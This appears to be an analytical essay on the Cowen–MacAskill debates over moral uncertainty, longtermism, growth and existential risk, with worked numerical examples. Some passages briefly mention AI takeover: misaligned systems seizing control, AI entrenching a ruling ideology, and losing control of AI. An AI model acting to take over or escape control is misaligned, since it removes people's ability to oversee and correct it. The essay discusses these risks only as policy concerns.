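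Cowen's bet does not expose a contradiction, because someone who values humans even slightly more than aliens will choose the human side every time, just as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may always order tea. Large risks are a better test of how partial MacAskill is. Suppose he believes equally in a view that weights the two sides 1:1 and a view that weights humans 10:1, for an average of 5.5:1. Suppose also that only one side can survive the war and that humans have a 40 percent chance of winning without the weapon. If the aliens' survival counts as 1, not using the weapon is worth 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6, or 2.8, and using it is worth 0.5 × 5.5, or 2.75. He therefore narrowly refuses to use it, as he said he would.

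If the partial view instead favors humans by 10,000 to 1, the average is about 5,000 to 1 and using the weapon is clearly better. MacAskill still believes the impartial view just as strongly, but it now has almost no effect on the decision. So his compromise works only if the stakes are not enormous on either view. Even the milder average would favor using the weapon if humans were losing badly enough.

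In a talk that December, Cowen recalled the exchange and said he did not think MacAskill had an answer, but the transcript shows that MacAskill gave one. Cowen also said in the talk that people and governments today are far too partial and should become less so, but that nobody can avoid taking a side in a large enough comparison. He argued that because partiality is an inescapable part of human psychology, moral theory cannot be fully free of it either. That conclusion needs further argument. Perhaps almost everyone would fight for the humans, but parents would also favor their own children when judging a contest, and few people think that makes the favoritism fair.

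### Wild animals and abortion

MacAskill thinks that concern for wild animals is only a few steps from common sense. People care about their pets' well-being, and an animal does not matter less because it was born in the wild. Cowen asked whether humans should then destroy nature, if wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. MacAskill called this a possible implication, but said it was very unlikely to be the best use of anyone's effort when the long-run future is so much larger. He also does not know whether wild animals' lives are good. He finds this very unclear if well-being consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but more likely if it consists of getting what one wants, because animals generally want to stay alive. He would be wary of "paving over the jungle" on such weak evidence, and favored more research. His answer relies mostly on ignorance about wild animals' lives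 and little on his compromise between moral theories, so Cowen's question would be much harder to answer if research showed that most of those lives are terrible.

MacAskill relied more heavily on the compromise between moral views in his answer on abortion. Cowen argued that if more happy people make the world better, effective altruists should oppose abortion. MacAskill replied that the number of people alive today matters mainly through its effect on the long-term future. A very successful fertility program might add a billion people, while extinction would prevent trillions upon trillions from ever living. He also doubted that restricting women's reproductive rights was the best way to encourage larger families. Cowen said it could be the 37th-best way and still do some good, and that if MacAskill was willing to subsidize births, taxing the alternative was the same policy in reverse.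 MacAskill answered that other moral views also count. Giving to charity is good, he said, but that doesn't mean the state should lock up people who don't give. Someone who gives weight to rights can consistently support a subsidy and oppose a ban, even if both would lead to the same number of births.

### Whether moral uncertainty can stop the train

Peter McLaughlin argued in *Getting on a different train* (2022) that this kind of compromise cannot protect MacAskill for long. Combining several moral theories into a single ranking is another way of weighing values against each other, so Cowen's theorem applies to it too. As with reckless theories, a little belief is then enough to decide what to do, so someone with only 1 percent confidence in utilitarianism may have to follow it whenever trillions of lives are at stake. A utilitarian view can take over in the same way the partial view did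 in the alien example.

Several readers replied that this happens only if people put all the theories on a common scale and average them. One alternative, variance voting, first adjusts each theory's scores so they are equally spread out over the available options, which means higher stakes give no theory extra influence. If the choice is only whether to use the weapon against the aliens, the two views count equally whether the partial one favors humans by 10 to 1 or by 10,000 to 1. Someone who believes both views equally gets a tie, and a little more confidence in either view breaks it. The drawback is that adding a third option can change how the first two rank against each other.

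McLaughlin answered that such methods escape swamping only by giving up universal domain. If people can refuse to compare stakes across theories, he saw no good reason to forbid them from treating values as incomparable within a theory. One reader objected that variance voting ranks any finite set of options, provided each theory does, but McLaughlin doubted that it could be extended to infinite sets. Cowen proposed the same limit in 2001. It matters less in practice, because people choose from a finite number of options.

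McLaughlin was more than 60 percent confident that people should give up universal domain and use utilitarianism only as a model valid in some contexts. But he thought Cowen was wrong to define those contexts by scale. Effective altruists start from the idea that some ways of helping do vastly more good than others, and they would have to give up that idea if they ignored large numbers.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a more practical proposal in *The train to crazy town*, published in June 2026. He suggests that people divide their resources among worldviews roughly in proportion to how credible they find each one, and spend each share as that worldview recommends. If a donor with $10,000 put 50 percent of her confidence in helping people alive today, 30 percent in protecting the long-term future and 20 percent in helping animals, she would give them $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000.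 If longtermists then persuaded her that the future was a million times larger than she had thought, their share would stay at $3,000 unless she also found their worldview more credible.

Dividing resources among worldviews prevents swamping and stops people from ignoring a strange idea that may turn out to be right. Chappell presents it as a safeguard for people who reason imperfectly, and admits that the way of dividing resources is partly arbitrary. He also wants to rule out double-or-nothing bets on the world's existence in practice, because human calculations are too unreliable to trust with them. That is a good reason to refuse a real offer, but it does not explain what would be wrong with accepting one if the odds were known for certain. People also cannot divide every choice as they can divide money. MacAskill could split his donations among several worldviews, but he would have to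 either fight for the aliens or not.

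## How to help the long-term future: reducing specific risks, or growth and culture

Longtermists who want to act now, rather than save their money for later, usually think the present is an unusually influential time. Cowen doubted that anyone can know this. Few people in 1720 knew that an industrial revolution was coming, he said, and nobody he knows can predict foreign policy even two years ahead. MacAskill partly agreed, citing the early Christians, who thought they lived at the turning point of history because they expected the kingdom of God to arrive soon. Cowen pointed out that their religion did shape the world, and MacAskill agreed that their time was influential, "just not for the reasons they thought." He had more faith in the American founders' judgment of their own influence. John Adams expected their institutions, including any mistakes in them, to last for thousands of years.

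MacAskill's main evidence about the present is his argument that 2 percent growth cannot last 10,000 years. He told Cowen that such growth would produce about a trillion trillion (10<sup>24</sup>) times today's world output for every atom within 10,000 light-years. His own figures give only 10<sup>20</sup>, and correct compounding lowers that to 10<sup>19</sup>. The argument still holds, because 10<sup>19</sup> world economies per atom is just as impossible.

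Even so, a brief period of fast growth is not necessarily an influential one, since rapid change could also wipe out whatever people achieve now. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Will MacAskill* (2022), MacAskill described one way its effects might last. Values might stop changing altogether if one ideology came to dominate the world and used artificial intelligence to stay in power, because digital rulers need not die. He put the chance of this happening this century at about 10 percent. In Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), he said that calling the present the most influential time of all is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong arguments.

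### Faster growth or a longer future

MacAskill expects economic growth to level off, perhaps not for centuries but certainly within 10,000 years. A policy that speeds up growth therefore mostly brings later prosperity forward, whereas preventing extinction or improving lasting values makes a difference for as long as people exist.

Suppose humanity will survive for a million years, and better science policy brings every stage of development forward by ten years. People gain about ten extra years at the highest standard of living, or one part in 100,000 of the whole future. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points would be worth as much. But if humanity will last only 500 years, closer to what Cowen expects, the equivalent cut would be two percentage points, which is far harder to achieve. Much of the dispute over growth is therefore about how long humanity will last.

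MacAskill also thinks most technology arrives eventually, whoever invents it. Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist behind the Green Revolution, sometimes gets credit for saving a billion lives. MacAskill told Patel that the true figure may be tens of millions, because others would soon have made similar advances. He thinks values depend much more on chance and are therefore a better target for anyone hoping to change the distant future.

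Cowen replied that growth itself reduces existential risk because it produces better institutions, and that countries with poor growth records lack the institutions to fight off a real threat to humanity. In 2018, Wiblin had asked him on Conversations with Tyler whether going from 4 percent growth to 8 percent would make anyone safer. Cowen answered that the United States was growing at only 2.7 percent in a strong recovery, far below a dangerous rate, and that slow growth leaves less money for defense and for the science that might stop an asteroid. His argument leaves out that rich countries also built the nuclear arsenals and the laboratories that can engineer pathogens.

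MacAskill accepted a good deal of Cowen's case. Since the future is hard to predict, he said, it makes sense to keep pushing on things that have worked well for 200 years, such as innovation, democracy, cooperation and trust. He compared this to investing, and thought longtermists could probably "beat the market" by picking particular risks to work on. But he thought that beyond some point longtermism turns into building a flourishing society.

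### Nuclear war, AI and small risks that add up

In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, Cowen explained why he doubts that longtermists can beat the market. He considers nuclear war a larger danger than AI, and said he was at least fifty times more worried about it than some effective altruists he knew. He thinks a major nuclear war probably would not kill everyone but would set civilization back many millennia, with no obvious way to recover and no defense against the next asteroid. MacAskill's view of technology implies that civilization could recover, since survivors would have the same incentives to industrialize as their ancestors.

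Cowen thought a nuclear war was most likely to start from the fighting in Ukraine or a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan. He did not think effective altruists, or he himself, had anything special to add on either subject. He argued that if these are the main existential risks, worrying about them amounts to ordinary concern with foreign policy, of the kind American officials already had in 1953.

Cowen could see a case for stopping all AI progress if someone had a magic wand, but no one has one. He considered the United Nations powerless and thought the practical question was whether the United States or China would develop powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to win, so he favored going "full steam ahead." He also had little hope for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even if researchers aligned 97 percent of powerful systems, the other 3 percent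 could still take over. This is hard to reconcile with his wish to win the race, because an American lead offers little protection if American systems are among the 3 percent.

More generally, Cowen argued that although a major nuclear war is very unlikely in any one year, the risk accumulates over time, and weapons of mass destruction will probably get cheaper. He concluded that the world as we know it will probably last less than a thousand years, and that hopes of settling the galaxy in 30,000 years look more like Pascal's wager than a reason to act. He gave no figure for the annual risk, but at 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding such a war is 37 percent over 1,000 years and about one in 11 trillion over 30,000 years. At 0.5 percent, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is 0.7 percent.

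In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what a constant risk of extinction would mean for longtermists. He assumes that every century of human life has the same value, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. If the risk is 20 percent a century, reaching the end of this century is worth five centuries of human life on average. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points, so it gains half a century's value. If the risk is 2 percent, reaching the end of the century is worth fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century's value.

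If *r* is the risk per century and *v* the value of a century, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is *fv* whatever the risk. Eliminating this century's risk would therefore gain one century's value, which is a great deal of good but far less than the trillions of lives that longtermists usually cite. Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions help less than one might expect. At 20 percent risk, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century's value.

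### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can escape this result if the risk is high now but will later fall, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. His figures show how large the change would have to be. In each case, he assumes a risk of 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk. He measures the gain in centuries of human life.

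| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The danger has to pass quickly, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad doubts both. People usually consider the present dangerous because technology has become powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger by managing the other risks. This is a large omission because so many longtermists focus on AI.

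Thorstad's critics reply that he would need to be almost certain. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 reply to a related argument by Thorstad, makes a similar point about the chance of reducing risk to nearly zero. Thorstad has conceded that on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils restores the enormous values.

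That concession helps longtermists less than it seems to. If the danger lasts two centuries, a one-in-a-million chance of safety afterward adds one century's value only if the safe future is worth more than 60 million centuries like this one. Anyone who relies on so small a chance is again multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous values, the reasoning that MacAskill distrusts. If the chance of safety is one in ten, a future worth about 600 centuries is enough. MacAskill therefore needs some positive reason to expect the danger to pass.

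The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that economic growth, Cowen's preferred policy, can bring the danger of catastrophe to an end. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a 0.2 percent risk each year. If this takes 200 years, the chance of getting through is 67 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, it takes 100 years and the chance is 82 percent. If progress stops during the dangerous stage, the yearly risk continues and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

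*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also explains why the danger might fall. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to pay more for safety. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Cowen posted the abstract of Aschenbrenner's first draft in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019) and later gave comments on the paper. When he posted the newest abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), his only comment was "Self-recommending." That version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high, and that growing more slowly than that sacrifices both income and safety.

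The model does not justify speeding up everything. If dangerous technologies advance faster while safety measures do not, the chance of survival can fall to zero. Speed may also bring no benefit if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than living with them, because faster progress then only brings the same risks sooner. The 2024 paper's strongest results assume that governments respond sensibly to risk. Thorstad thinks they will spend too little, because each country would suffer only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would rather leave prevention to others.

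A 2019 comment on the first draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raises a more serious problem for Cowen. Fear of losing to a rival can push countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Cowen himself describes AI this way, and thinks the United States can't risk slowing down while China is racing. Yet for growth to protect humanity, he needs rich societies to buy safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Growiec and Prettner, models a world in which nobody pays for safety. In their model, if advanced AI runs the economy and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth makes extinction more likely. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, society should tolerate very little of this risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

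Trammell and Aschenbrenner's advice falls between Cowen's and MacAskill's positions. They write that people who care only about survival should often welcome technological progress, and should support well-targeted safety measures that slow growth only a little. If there is a dangerous period and it is short, such measures are worth far more than Thorstad's constant-risk model implies.

### Opera, universities and culture

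Cowen also thinks effective altruists neglect benefits that nobody can measure. He asked why they criticize gifts to top universities, which produce so much innovation, including MacAskill's own work. MacAskill said such gifts were far from the worst kind of charity, and that his colleagues had funded research institutes at Oxford and elsewhere. He objected to unrestricted gifts to places like Harvard, which already have enormous endowments and are less suited to promoting research than organizations devoted solely to it.

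They disagreed more sharply over opera. Cowen argued that performances of *The Magic Flute* and *Fidelio* keep alive eighteenth- and nineteenth-century ideals of liberty, and that the return seems very high, although he will never be able to measure it. MacAskill still wanted to quantify the return. He said that no experiment could settle the matter, but that he could set an upper limit by estimating how many people an opera reaches and how much more good each might do as a result.

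Suppose a run of performances costs $1 million and reaches 10,000 people. If the same money could save 200 lives at $5,000 each, the performances would match that only if listeners went on to do extra good equal, on average, to a fiftieth of a saved life. That seems a lot to expect from one Mozart performance. But the estimate depends on how MacAskill treats the rare listener who goes on to do something extraordinary, and longtermists rely on rare, enormous outcomes to argue for their own projects.

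Cowen then compared opera to a firing squad. The marksmen together kill someone even if no single one makes a difference, and the whole network of performances matters even though no single one matters much. MacAskill replied that if another performance really adds nothing, even on average, then opera already has too much money. The good done by past performances doesn't pass to the next one, just as a vote adds nothing to an election that is already certain. MacAskill is right about the next performance, but if opera as a whole is valuable, closing enough houses must do harm at some point, and a donor may not know how close that point is.

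MacAskill gave Patel another possible argument against opera. He said one explanation for why Britain industrialized before Germany is that Germany's best minds were busy making amazing music, which does not compound the way making textiles does. This seems to conflict with his belief that culture has very long-lasting effects.

Cowen said that perhaps his biggest difference with effective altruism was that its members spend too much time on questions such as how many chickens are worth a cow, and too little on improving institutions and management, which depend on culture. MacAskill largely agreed, which surprised Cowen. He said that a movement full of people trained in science and engineering will tend to look for technological fixes, and that reading history had convinced him that culture is enormously important. He called effective altruism a cultural innovation and thought it might drive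 moral progress much as the scientific revolution drove discovery. He also insisted that trying to do the most good does not require measuring everything.

His best historical example is John Stuart Mill. MacAskill told Patel that Mill's campaign for women's suffrage had held up much better than his worry about coal. This supports Cowen's suspicion of specific forecasts, though one man's record is weak evidence. If effective altruism matters mainly as a culture, who joins it also matters. Cowen predicted at St Andrews that the American movement would gradually become a branch of Democratic Party thinking about philanthropy, more global and effective than most but less philosophical.

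### MacAskill's test

MacAskill admitted to Patel that nobody may know for a thousand years whether he or Cowen is right, but suggested a way to get some evidence sooner. Longtermists would support his view if they made specific, measurable forecasts about AI or biotechnology and then acted in ways that clearly reduced the risks. People working without firm predictions would support the view of Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison, who thinks similarly, if what they produced proved good for the long term after perhaps ten years.

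His first example, the coronavirus, does not separate the two sides, because MacAskill acknowledged that Cowen, like effective altruists, recognized early that it would be serious. The record on AI is more informative. MacAskill correctly told Patel in 2022 that the leading models would keep getting larger and more powerful, but in Yascha Mounk's later interview, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he said progress had gone far faster than surveys of forecasters and AI researchers had predicted. His priorities also changed. By 2020, AI had come to stand out "a bit less" for him, according to Wiblin and Harris, but he told Mounk that it was now the most important problem, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

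He estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance of losing control of AI in a way that causes mass harm, and also worried that a small group might use AI to seize power. He said forecasters with good records expected AI to match people at essentially all mental tasks in the early 2030s. He wanted governments to track advanced chips so that the United States and China could later agree to slow down together if they needed to. In 2022, Cowen had dismissed a freeze because nobody could enforce one, and chip tracking is meant to solve that problem.

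Longtermists have achieved less on the second half of the test, which requires them to have reduced the risks. MacAskill said the world had done almost nothing since COVID to prepare for another pandemic, although stockpiling masks and monitoring wastewater would be sensible even for milder diseases. His best example to Mounk of people reducing a long-term danger was climate change, where the worst outcomes looked much less likely than they had five years earlier. He gave much of the credit to an environmental movement that began in the 1970s or earlier, long before effective altruism. That movement targeted a specific risk, as MacAskill recommends, but it succeeded partly by changing what people cared about, which is closer to what Cowen had in mind.
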